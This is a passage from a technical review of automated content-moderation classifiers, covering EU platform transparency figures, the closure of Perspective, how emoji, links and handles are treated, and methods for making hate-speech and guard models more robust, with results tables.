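$$\pi = \frac{1-a}{1-2r+r/p}$$

The last column of the table applies this formula to each platform's figures.

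| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied share harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.52 | 1% or less |
| Instagram | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.73 | Under 2% |
| LinkedIn | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.87 | About 7% |
| Pinterest | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.93 | About 74% |
| Snapchat | 0.84 | 0.94 | 0.95 | Impossible |
| TikTok | 0.918 | 0.976 | 0.938 | About 96% |
| X | 0.988 | 0.998 | 0.987 | About 75% |
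| YouTube, user content | 0.989 | 0.864 | 0.0015 | About 1% |

YouTube's figures would fit a sample in which about 1% of the content broke the rules and automation caught 15 in every 10,000 violations. TikTok's would fit a set made up almost entirely of violations, perhaps posts that its systems or users had already flagged. Recall on such a set is weak evidence of how well a platform finds harmful posts that nobody flagged, so TikTok's recall of 0.938 doesn't show that it finds more harm than Facebook, whose recall is 0.52. Snapchat's three figures can't all come from one set of posts, though they could be averages over several.

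*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) requires platforms to report accuracy, precision and recall "for automatically removed content". Platforms can calculate precision from removed posts alone, but for recall they also need to estimate how many harmful posts stayed up. Each platform has to choose a method for making that estimate and describe it.

The overall figures also leave out most of the detail needed for a comparison with research classifiers. They don't separate hate speech from spam or nudity, or text from images and video. The regulation lists the false positive rate only as an example of what a platform might add. Platforms must report results by language, but Trujillo and colleagues found that only Facebook and Instagram covered all 24 official EU languages. None of the required figures separate posts with links, handles or emoji from other posts.

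*Et glansbillede af gennemsigtighed* (2026), by the Danish government centre Center for sociale medier, tech og demokrati, examined the same set of reports. Snapchat had put 91% of the moderation decisions it made on its own initiative in an unclear "other" category, and Facebook 70%, so even the kind of harm is often unknown.

According to the European Commission, platforms have reversed 30% of the 165 million moderation decisions that users appealed through internal complaint systems since the Digital Services Act took effect. The figure includes decisions made by people, and users probably appeal more often when they think a decision was wrong, so it isn't an error rate for classifiers.

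### The closure of Perspective

Perspective will close on December 31, 2026, and Jigsaw won't help users move to another service. Jigsaw says there is now less demand for a standalone tool of this kind. Much research relied on Perspective, so the closure affects past results as well as future ones.

Those results were already hard to reproduce. Jigsaw retrained the model without letting users keep using an older version, according to Hartmann and colleagues' April 2026 review of research on Perspective. They cite a 2023 study that rescored RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of sentence openings for testing language models. With the newer version of Perspective, about 10,000 prompts changed from toxic to non-toxic and 232 changed the other way, which reduced the number labelled toxic by 49%. The rescoring also changed the order of a toxicity ranking of 37 language models. A researcher who compared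 old scores with new ones could have mistaken a change in Perspective for a change in the texts or in a language model.

After the closure, nobody will be able to check Perspective's published scores by running the text again, including the scores on emoji and random tweets discussed in earlier sections. It will also be too late to investigate some known biases. Perspective gave an abusive Hindi word a score of 0.10 and the same insult in English 0.97. Outsiders could measure such differences, but they couldn't trace the cause without information about the annotators and their instructions. Hartmann and colleagues have asked Jigsaw to release the model versions and annotation guidelines.

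An archive of Perspective's scores covers 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets. It contains identifiers and scores but not the texts, so researchers have to get those from the original datasets, and some may no longer be available. Future researchers will be able to use the archive to compare a new classifier with Perspective on the same posts. But it has no scores for altered versions of those posts, so anyone who wants to know how removing a link or a handle changes Perspective's scores has to test this before the service closes.

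The obvious replacements for Perspective have some of the same problems. OpenAI's moderation service is free, but users call it by a name that always points to the latest model, so scores could again change without notice. Detoxify, an open classifier trained on Jigsaw's public competition data, covers seven languages, compared with Perspective's 18. Researchers can keep an exact copy of guard models with downloadable weights, such as Llama Guard, but they would also have to record the policy prompt they used, because it tells the model what counts as harmful.

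## Experiments on reducing the loss

To reduce the accuracy its classifier loses on live posts, a platform can try cleaning each post before classifying it, starting from a model already trained on social media, training on more suitable examples or changing the training objective. All of these have drawbacks, and few of the experiments compare posts that differ only in their links, handles or emoji.

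### Removing, masking or keeping noise

Normalisation is the easiest remedy because it needs no new labels. Developers can delete a link, handle or emoji, replace it with a placeholder or description, or leave it unchanged. Deletion is common. *Cross-lingual Zero- and Few-shot Hate Speech Detection Utilising Frozen Transformer Language Models* (2020) gives the usual reasons: particular user names or links may be associated with one class, and shortened links may not help prediction. *Efficient Hate Speech Detection* (2025), a comparison of 38 models, also deletes links and handles.

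A placeholder such as @USER also prevents a classifier from associating one person's name with hate, and it loses less information. The classifier might still learn a false cue from the placeholder itself, as Ramponi and Tonelli's Twitter classifier may have done.

Removing links, hashtags, handles and emoji can leave a post with no text. *Extending a Parliamentary Corpus with MPs' Tweets* (Bagci, Abusaleh et al., 2025) describes MultiParTweet, a collection of 39,546 tweets, many of them by German politicians. The researchers removed all four before using text models to label topic, sentiment and emotion, which left 5,625 tweets (14%) with no text. Of those, 3,947 had a picture or video that another model could analyse, and the other 1,678 had nothing usable left.

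On a platform, one of the emptied posts might be a reply containing only a person's handle, a clown emoji and a link to a photo of them. A text classifier would have to give it the same score as every other empty post. The 14% figure is probably high for an ordinary timeline, because nearly half of the tweets in MultiParTweet contain media and the researchers searched specifically for some of those. However, it doesn't count tweets that cleaning reduced to a word or two.

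Emoji are probably the riskiest of these elements to delete. In *The Hidden Language of Harm*, GPT-4o identified an emoji that expressed or intensified the offence in 7,142 of 9,285 offensive tweets (77%). Many of these tweets presumably also contain an insult in words, so a classifier wouldn't miss all of them without the emoji.

Reimann and Dakota (2021), in *Examining the Effects of Preprocessing on the Detection of Offensive Language*, compared all three treatments of emoji on the same German tweets. They trained classifiers on 3,996 tweets and tested them on 3,031, about a third of which were offensive. Two of the classifiers were BERT models, DeepAI and dbmdz, pretrained on different collections of German text. Handles were placeholders throughout, so only the treatment of emoji differs between the rows of the table. Precision and recall are for offensive tweets, and all scores are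 out of 100.

| Emoji | DeepAI, macro F1 | DeepAI, precision | DeepAI, recall | dbmdz, macro F1 | dbmdz, precision | dbmdz, recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removed | 72.7 | 66.3 | 57.9 | 69.0 | 84.1 | 38.1 |
| Kept | 71.3 | 78.6 | 44.7 | 71.9 | 80.2 | 45.4 |
| Replaced with German descriptions | 71.3 | 58.5 | 66.6 | 72.6 | 73.4 | 50.8 |

Removing emoji raised DeepAI's macro F1 by 1.4 points and lowered dbmdz's by 2.9. Reimann and Dakota warn that scores also varied with the random starting point of training. They report only one run per setting, so differences of this size may be due to chance.

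Replacing emoji with words made both models catch more offensive tweets but also flag more harmless ones. DeepAI's false positive rate rose from 5.7% to 22.2% while its macro F1 stayed the same, so the change mostly made the model more likely to flag any tweet. On a platform where 0.7% of posts were offensive, replacing emoji would lower precision from about 5% to 2% at these rates.

Results for individual emoji show why replacement can help or hurt. Of the 37 tweets with a middle finger emoji, 35 were offensive. DeepAI caught 13 of these when the researchers replaced emoji, split hashtags into words and corrected capital letters, but only 2 of the same 13 without those steps. Only 3 of the 14 tweets with a pig face emoji were offensive, but a support vector machine, an older type of classifier, flagged 11 of the 14 after replacement. The German for "pig face" was on the classifier's list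 of slurs.

*Battling Hateful Content in Indic Languages HASOC '21* (2021) also reports mixed results. Converting emoji to text slightly lowered scores for detecting hate, although it seemed to help the models pick up sentiment and indirect insults. Deleting hashtags worked better than keeping them. Reimann and Dakota instead split hashtags into separate words, which raised dbmdz's score from 71.9 to 74.5 and lowered DeepAI's from 71.3 to 68.6. In tests, the effect of deleting or masking links and handles has also varied by model and dataset.

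A reasonable default is to prepare posts the same way as the text the model was first trained on. *InfoMiner at WNUT-2020 Task 2* (2020), an entry in a competition to find informative tweets about Covid-19, did this with several models. It replaced handles and links with the placeholders used in the original training data for the two models first trained on tweets, and deleted them for the others.

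### Pretraining on tweets and forum posts

Before a model learns to recognise harm, it learns language from unlabelled text, a stage called pretraining. For models like BERT, developers hide some of the tokens in a text and train the model to predict them from the rest. If $x_t$ is a hidden token and $\tilde{X}$ is the text with the gaps, the loss for that token is

$$\ell_t = -\log p(x_t \mid \tilde{X})$$

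The loss is small when the model gives the right token a high probability. Pretraining on posts can therefore teach a model how people use slang, emoji and placeholders without labelled data.

BERTweet, released in 2020, was trained on English tweets and later did well on Nigerian ones too, but it differs from its competitors in several other ways. *Sensitive Content Classification in Social Media* (Antypas, Sen and colleagues, 2024) provides a closer comparison. It fine-tuned RoBERTa and a version with the same architecture trained on 154 million tweets, using the same labelled tweets for both. In separating sensitive tweets from others, the tweet-trained version had a macro F1 of 84.4, compared with 82.4 for RoBERTa. In sorting them into categories, it scored 67.7, compared with 64.7 for RoBERTa.

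Nearly all of the three-point gain came from two small categories, self-harm (F1 rose from 34.3 to 50.6) and spam (52.0 to 59.1). Each makes up about 3% of the tweets, so chance could explain some of the improvement. Pretraining on tweets didn't help with "conflictual language", which covers hate speech and other attacks, the kind of harm most safety classifiers are meant to detect. The tweet-trained model scored 59.6 on this category, slightly below RoBERTa's 60.6.

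Continued pretraining means taking a pretrained model and training it on new text with the same task, which takes less computing than starting again. *Toward Generalized Cross-Lingual Hateful Language Detection with Web-Scale Data* tests this with 2.78 million texts in English, German, Spanish and Vietnamese. To find conversational text, the researchers kept web pages whose addresses contained words such as "thread", "forum" or "reply". They also required each page to include a label marking it as a discussion, comment, blog post or something similar.

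The table gives macro F1 across all 16 test sets. HateBERT is BERT further pretrained on 1.5 million Reddit posts from banned communities.

| Labelled training data | BERT | HateBERT | BERT, continued on web text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven datasets | 71.6 | 70.7 | 73.1 |
| Seven datasets and 46,000 machine-labelled texts | 75.2 | 74.7 | 75.7 |
| Sixteen datasets | 81.5 | 79.9 | 82.1 |

The gain over ordinary BERT in these multilingual tests was only 0.5 to 1.5 points, less than the average of about three points given in the abstract. Some narrower tests showed larger gains. A model further pretrained on German web text and then trained on German labels scored 75.0 on German tests, compared with 71.9 for BERT. Using sixteen labelled datasets instead of seven made a much larger difference, raising BERT's score by ten points. HateBERT came last in every row, so pretraining on abusive text doesn't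 seem to help by itself. Forum pages probably contain few retweet markers or Twitter handles, and the experiment doesn't show whether the gain came from handling noise better.

Developers can also change which words the model concentrates on during pretraining. Niaouri, Ghilene and colleagues (2025), in *[MASK]ED*, scored each token by how strongly it was associated with particular categories of text or topics, and used that score, $w_t$, to weight the loss:

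$$L = \frac{\sum_t a_t\,w_t\,\ell_t}{\sum_t a_t}$$

Here $a_t$ is 1 for a hidden token and 0 for any other. Suppose the hidden tokens are an insult with a loss of 2.0 and the word "the" with a loss of 0.5. Weighting the insult by 0.9 and "the" by 0.1 raises the insult's share of the total loss from 80% to 97%, so the model learns mostly from predicting the insult.

Niaouri and colleagues give extra weight to tokens associated with hate in the training data, to help the model learn the different contexts in which they appear. This is almost the reverse of the artifact masking described earlier, which hides such tokens from the classifier. The paper reports consistent improvements on ten datasets. However, a spurious token such as "rt" also gets extra weight if it is associated with hate in the training data.

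### Perspective's character-level model

Perspective's character-level model, which Lees and colleagues described in 2022, may cope better with disguised words. "Idi0t" shares four of its five characters with "idiot", whereas a word-piece tokeniser may replace one familiar token with several unrelated ones. The character-level model also can't replace an emoji with an "unknown" token.

The drawback of character-level models is their longer input. The tweets used by Antypas and colleagues averaged about 175 characters, while those used by Barbieri and colleagues averaged about 39 word pieces. A standard transformer compares every unit of text with every other, so four or five times as many units means roughly 16 to 25 times as many comparisons. Character-level models can reduce the number of comparisons by merging neighbouring characters early on.

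Perspective performs well, but this may be due to its training data rather than its design, as with its lead on random tweets. In Antypas and colleagues' tests, its F1 for conflictual language was 64.0, the highest of 14 set-ups and just above GPT-4o's 63.4. The weak HatemojiCheck results from 2021 predate the description of the new model, so they provide little evidence of how it performs. To isolate the effect of the design, researchers would have to train two otherwise identical models on the same comments, one using characters and the other word pieces.

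### X-Sensitive and machine-labelled data

Antypas and colleagues built X-Sensitive, the dataset used in those tests, for social media. It contains 8,000 tweets, each labelled for conflictual language, profanity, sexual content, drugs, self-harm and spam. To find the tweets, they expanded keyword lists with related terms and removed words that mostly brought up irrelevant tweets, such as "snow" for cocaine. At least three people labelled each tweet. A label applied if at least one of them chose it and nobody rejected it.

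About half of the 2,000 test tweets share no search keywords with the training tweets, so a model can't do well just by memorising those keywords. The table shows F1 scores for selected systems, macro-averaged for "Sensitive or not" and "All categories".

| System | Sensitive or not | All categories | Conflictual language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 (8B), fine-tuned on X-Sensitive | 85.6 | 69.8 | 61.7 |
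| Tweet-trained RoBERTa, fine-tuned on X-Sensitive | 84.4 | 67.7 | 59.6 |
| GPT-4o, with examples in the prompt | 83.3 | 67.9 | 63.4 |
| GPT-4o, no examples | 75.7 | 64.9 | 62.2 |
| Llama 3 (8B), no examples | 75.0 | 52.2 | 53.5 |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 72.0 | – | 63.1 |
| Perspective | 70.0 | – | 64.0 |
| Llama Guard 2 | 55.0 | – | 16.1 |

Fine-tuning raised Llama 3's score by more than ten points. With examples in its prompt, GPT-4o scored only about two points below the fine-tuned Llama 3, so it is an exception to Antypas and colleagues' conclusion that ready-made language models trail fine-tuned ones by 10 to 15%. All of these systems date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may depend less on fine-tuning or examples.

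Perspective and OpenAI's service recognised conflictual language at least as well as the fine-tuned models. The two services may have scored lower for "sensitive or not" partly because they don't cover some categories, such as drugs. Llama Guard 2's score of 16.1 probably has a similar cause. The researchers counted only its "hate" category for conflictual language, but conflictual language also includes attacks unrelated to a protected group.

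The fine-tuned models were also the only ones that had learned X-Sensitive's labelling rule from thousands of examples, so the comparison doesn't show how well they would do elsewhere. About 49% of the tweets are sensitive, whereas the researchers cite an estimate of 5 to 7% for real feeds. The tweets contain an average of 0.37 emoji each, but the published text has placeholders instead of handles. No one tested how removing the emoji would affect the results.

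Developers can also collect examples of one weakness, as HatemojiBuild did for emoji. A cheaper option is to have a language model label the texts. In the experiment with sixteen test sets, adding 46,000 web texts labelled by Qwen2.5-14B raised BERT's average from 71.6 to 75.2, but its score on the German sets fell by 3.5 points. Most of the English gain came from Davidson and colleagues' tweets, where the score rose from 49.4 to 78.4. On the other six English sets, the change was between −3.7 and +1.5 points.

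The likely explanation is a better match in labels. Qwen labelled 65% of the added English texts as hateful or offensive, and 83% of the tweets in Davidson and colleagues' dataset fall into those two classes. The extra data may have made BERT predict harm more often and classify offensive language as harmful. That would address prevalence shift and concept shift more than platform noise.

The benefit also depended on model size. With a larger set of web texts that four language models had labelled together, a 1-billion-parameter Llama model improved from 54.8 to 65.4, but a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model improved only from 76.1 to 76.7.

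### Separating hate from its target

Ordinary training rewards any pattern that predicts the label, even if it holds on only one platform. Rewriters trained with GRPO had a different objective, and researchers have also tried changing the objective for classifiers.

Sheth, Moraffah and colleagues (2024), in *Causality Guided Disentanglement for Cross-Platform Hate Speech Detection*, tried to separate the features of hate that vary between platforms from those that don't. They found that people attack different groups on different platforms, so they treated the target of the hate as the part that varies. Their system, CATCH, first uses RoBERTa to turn a post into a list of numbers, z. It then derives two representations from z. The first, $X_t$, approximates a choice among target categories such as race, religion and gender, which the system learns from labels. The second is meant to hold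 whatever makes a post hateful regardless of its target:

$$X_c = \mu_z + \Sigma_z \odot \varepsilon, \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I)$$

Small networks calculate $\mu_z$ and $\Sigma_z$ from z, and ε is a list of random numbers that the system multiplies element by element with $\Sigma_z$. A decoder tries to reconstruct the post from $X_t$ and $X_c$ together, but the hate classifier receives only $X_c$. The total loss is

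$$L = L_{\text{hate}} + 0.5\,\big(L_{\text{recon}} + 0.05\,L_{\text{target}} + 0.05\,L_{\text{causal}}\big)$$

The first term measures mistakes about hate, $L_{\text{recon}}$ measures mistakes in the reconstructed post, and $L_{\text{target}}$ includes mistakes about the target. $L_{\text{causal}}$ pulls $X_c$ towards a standard normal distribution, which limits how much information $X_c$ can carry. The decoder can already get the target from $X_t$, so this limit favours leaving the target out of $X_c$, but no term in the loss prevents $X_c$ from including it.

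Sheth and colleagues trained each system on posts from one platform (Gab, Reddit, Twitter or YouTube) and tested it on all four. The table shows each system's average macro F1 score for the four tests on the training platform and its average for the twelve tests on a different platform. PEACE is an earlier system that relies on sentiment and aggression.

| System | Same platform | Different platform |
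|---|---|---|
| HateBERT | 0.89 | 0.61 |
| HateXplain model | 0.88 | 0.60 |
| PEACE | 0.79 | 0.62 |
| CATCH | 0.81 | 0.66 |

CATCH had the best score in eleven of the twelve tests on a platform other than the one used for training, but on the same platform it averaged eight points lower than HateBERT. A platform with enough labelled posts of its own would therefore do better with HateBERT. Part of CATCH's cross-platform gain might come from its base model, RoBERTa, which is newer than the BERT model underlying HateBERT. GPT-4 averaged 0.65 on the four platforms with only a few examples in its prompt, so even in 2023 a general language model came close without special training.

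The method needs training posts labelled for the target of the hate as well as for hate itself, and many datasets don't have target labels. It also doesn't deal with links and user handles. Researchers could try putting these in the platform-dependent part, but Sheth and colleagues tested this only with the target.

### Giving paraphrases the same score

A guard model should give similar scores to two sentences with the same meaning. In *Guarding the Meaning*, Pinneri and Louizos (2025) give an example in which one polite refusal by a chatbot gets a safety score of 0.98 and another gets 0.41, which counts as unsafe. They trained guard models to be more consistent without new human labels.

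A language model first writes several paraphrases of a chatbot's response, then checks that each one keeps the original meaning. The guard model gives each of the n versions a probability of being safe, $p_i$. The method picks one target score for the whole set, $\hat{p}$, and training reduces the average distance from it:

$$L = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \lvert p_i - \hat{p}\rvert$$

The choice of target can change whether the model learns to classify a text as safe or unsafe. Suppose five versions score 0.30, 0.35, 0.40, 0.80 and 0.95. Their mean is 0.56, so training towards the mean would teach the model to classify all five as safe. Pinneri and Louizos instead choose the target according to how the scores are skewed. Here a few high scores skew the set upwards, so the target is the 25th percentile, 0.35, and the model learns to classify all five as unsafe. If a few low scores skew the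 set downwards, the target is the 75th percentile. If the scores are roughly symmetrical, the target is slightly below the middle.

The next table shows results for the largest version of each of three guard models. The flip rate is the share of responses for which at least one paraphrase changes the verdict. Accuracy comes from a separate benchmark with human labels, and all figures are percentages.

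| Guard model | Flip rate before | Flip rate after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 44.5 | 24.7 | 72.5 | 74.5 |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 (8B) | 27.9 | 9.1 | 80.8 | 82.9 |
| ShieldGemma (9B) | 29.8 | 15.7 | 47.7 | 49.1 |

These flip rates overstate how often verdicts change, because they give equal weight to responses that the model considered clearly unsafe, ambiguous and clearly safe. Even before training, Llama Guard 3 changed its verdict on only 0.25% of the clearly safe responses. A model can also be consistent without being accurate, since one that called everything safe would never change its verdict. Training towards the mean made the models call more responses safe and slightly lowered their accuracy.

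Pinneri and Louizos also tested styles that weren't in the training data, including legal language and pirate talk, and the improvement carried over only partly. For Llama Guard 3, the flip rate fell from 58% to 37% among clearly unsafe responses but rose from 6% to 10% among clearly safe ones. Granite Guardian's flip rate for clearly safe responses rose from 19% to 27%.

Developers could use the same method on posts by treating versions with different handles or links as paraphrases. They would first have to check that these changes preserve the meaning. If the paraphrases included copies of a threat without its knife emoji, training would teach the classifier to ignore the emoji. Pinneri and Louizos used only chatbot responses, so the effect on noisy posts is unknown.

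### Instruction tuning on 36 datasets

In *From Specialization to Generalization*, Edman, Dementieva and Fraser (2026) turned each dataset's labels into questions instead of reducing them to two classes. The model reads a text with a question, such as whether the text is hateful, and learns to produce the dataset's answer. This instruction tuning lets one model learn several definitions of harm without merging them.

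The researchers trained HIPPO, a version of the 4-billion-parameter language model Qwen3, on 36 English datasets containing about 650,000 examples in total. They tested it on 17 tasks from nine of the datasets. To see how it would handle unfamiliar data, they also trained nine versions, each without the training examples from one of the nine datasets, and tested each version on the dataset left out of its training.

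The table gives average scores out of 100. The last column covers only the five tasks of judging whether a text is hateful, offensive or sexist. The other tasks include identifying the type of hate, marking toxic words and rewriting toxic sentences.

| System | Had it trained on the tested dataset? | All 17 tasks | Five detection tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, prompted | No | 50.4 | 67.4 |
| GPT-5 mini, prompted | No | 55.3 | 74.6 |
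| HIPPO, without the tested dataset | No | 56.4 | 73.2 |
| Qwen3, tuned on one dataset at a time | Yes | 68.0 | 77.0 |
| HIPPO, trained on everything | Yes | 70.3 | 78.2 |
| Best published result for each task | Mostly | 68.5 | 80.3 |

Instruction tuning raised Qwen3's average on unfamiliar datasets by six points but lowered its score on 6 of the 17 tasks, including three that ask whether an insult has a target. The share of yes answers ranges from 51% to 88% across the datasets, so the model may have learned the wrong rate. HIPPO did about as well as GPT-5 mini, which had no special training. A platform that can afford to send its posts to a larger model might therefore gain little from tuning a small one, though Edman and colleagues didn't try to find the best prompts for either model.

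The comparison with specialised classifiers is less informative about unfamiliar data. Most of the best published results come from BERT-type models trained on the dataset in question, and the fully trained HIPPO beat the best result on 7 of the 17 tasks. Edman and colleagues argue that specialised classifiers can't generalise to new tasks in the same way. That is true when a task needs labels the classifier doesn't have, but the researchers didn't run one on the five detection tasks, where they could have.

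Two individual results are discouraging. The fully trained HIPPO scored 56.8 on tweets about immigrants and women, the dataset on which RoBERTa's score dropped sharply in *TweetEval*, while Qwen3 scored 58.1 without any tuning. When HIPPO hadn't trained on ParaDetox, its rewriting score on that dataset was 46.4, compared with 48.0 for the untuned model, so learning to recognise hate didn't make it a better rewriter.

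Training the 4-billion-parameter model took about a day on one Nvidia H100 chip. After training on English data, the fully trained model generally did worse than the untuned one at classification in other languages. The datasets left out of training came mostly from platforms the model had already seen, since many of the remaining datasets also come from Twitter, Reddit and Gab. None of the tests varied the links, handles or emoji.

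### The remedies compared

The gains in this table come from different tests and baselines, so their sizes aren't directly comparable. They are in points out of 100.

| Remedy | Shift it mainly addresses | Measured gain | Was noisy text tested directly? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacing emoji with words | Covariate | 0.0 and +0.7 macro F1 for two BERT models, compared with keeping emoji | Yes, but only emoji |
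| Pretraining on tweets | Covariate | +2.0 macro F1 for sensitive or not; −1.0 F1 for conflictual language | No; tested on tweets, but without varying the noise |
| Continued pretraining on web text | Covariate | +0.5 to +1.5 macro F1 in multilingual tests | No |
| Character-level model | Covariate | No controlled comparison | No |
| Fine-tuning on X-Sensitive | Covariate and concept | +10.6 macro F1 for Llama 3, in-domain | No; tested on tweets, but without varying the noise |
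| Adding machine-labelled web text | Prevalence and concept | +3.6 macro F1 for BERT, mostly from one dataset | No |
| Separating hate from its target | Covariate | +4 macro F1 over PEACE on other platforms; 8 points below HateBERT on the same platform | No |
| Paraphrase-consistency training | Covariate | +1.6 points of accuracy on average across six guard models | No; tested on chatbot responses |
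| Instruction tuning on many datasets | Covariate and concept | +6.0 on unfamiliar datasets, compared with prompting the same model | No |
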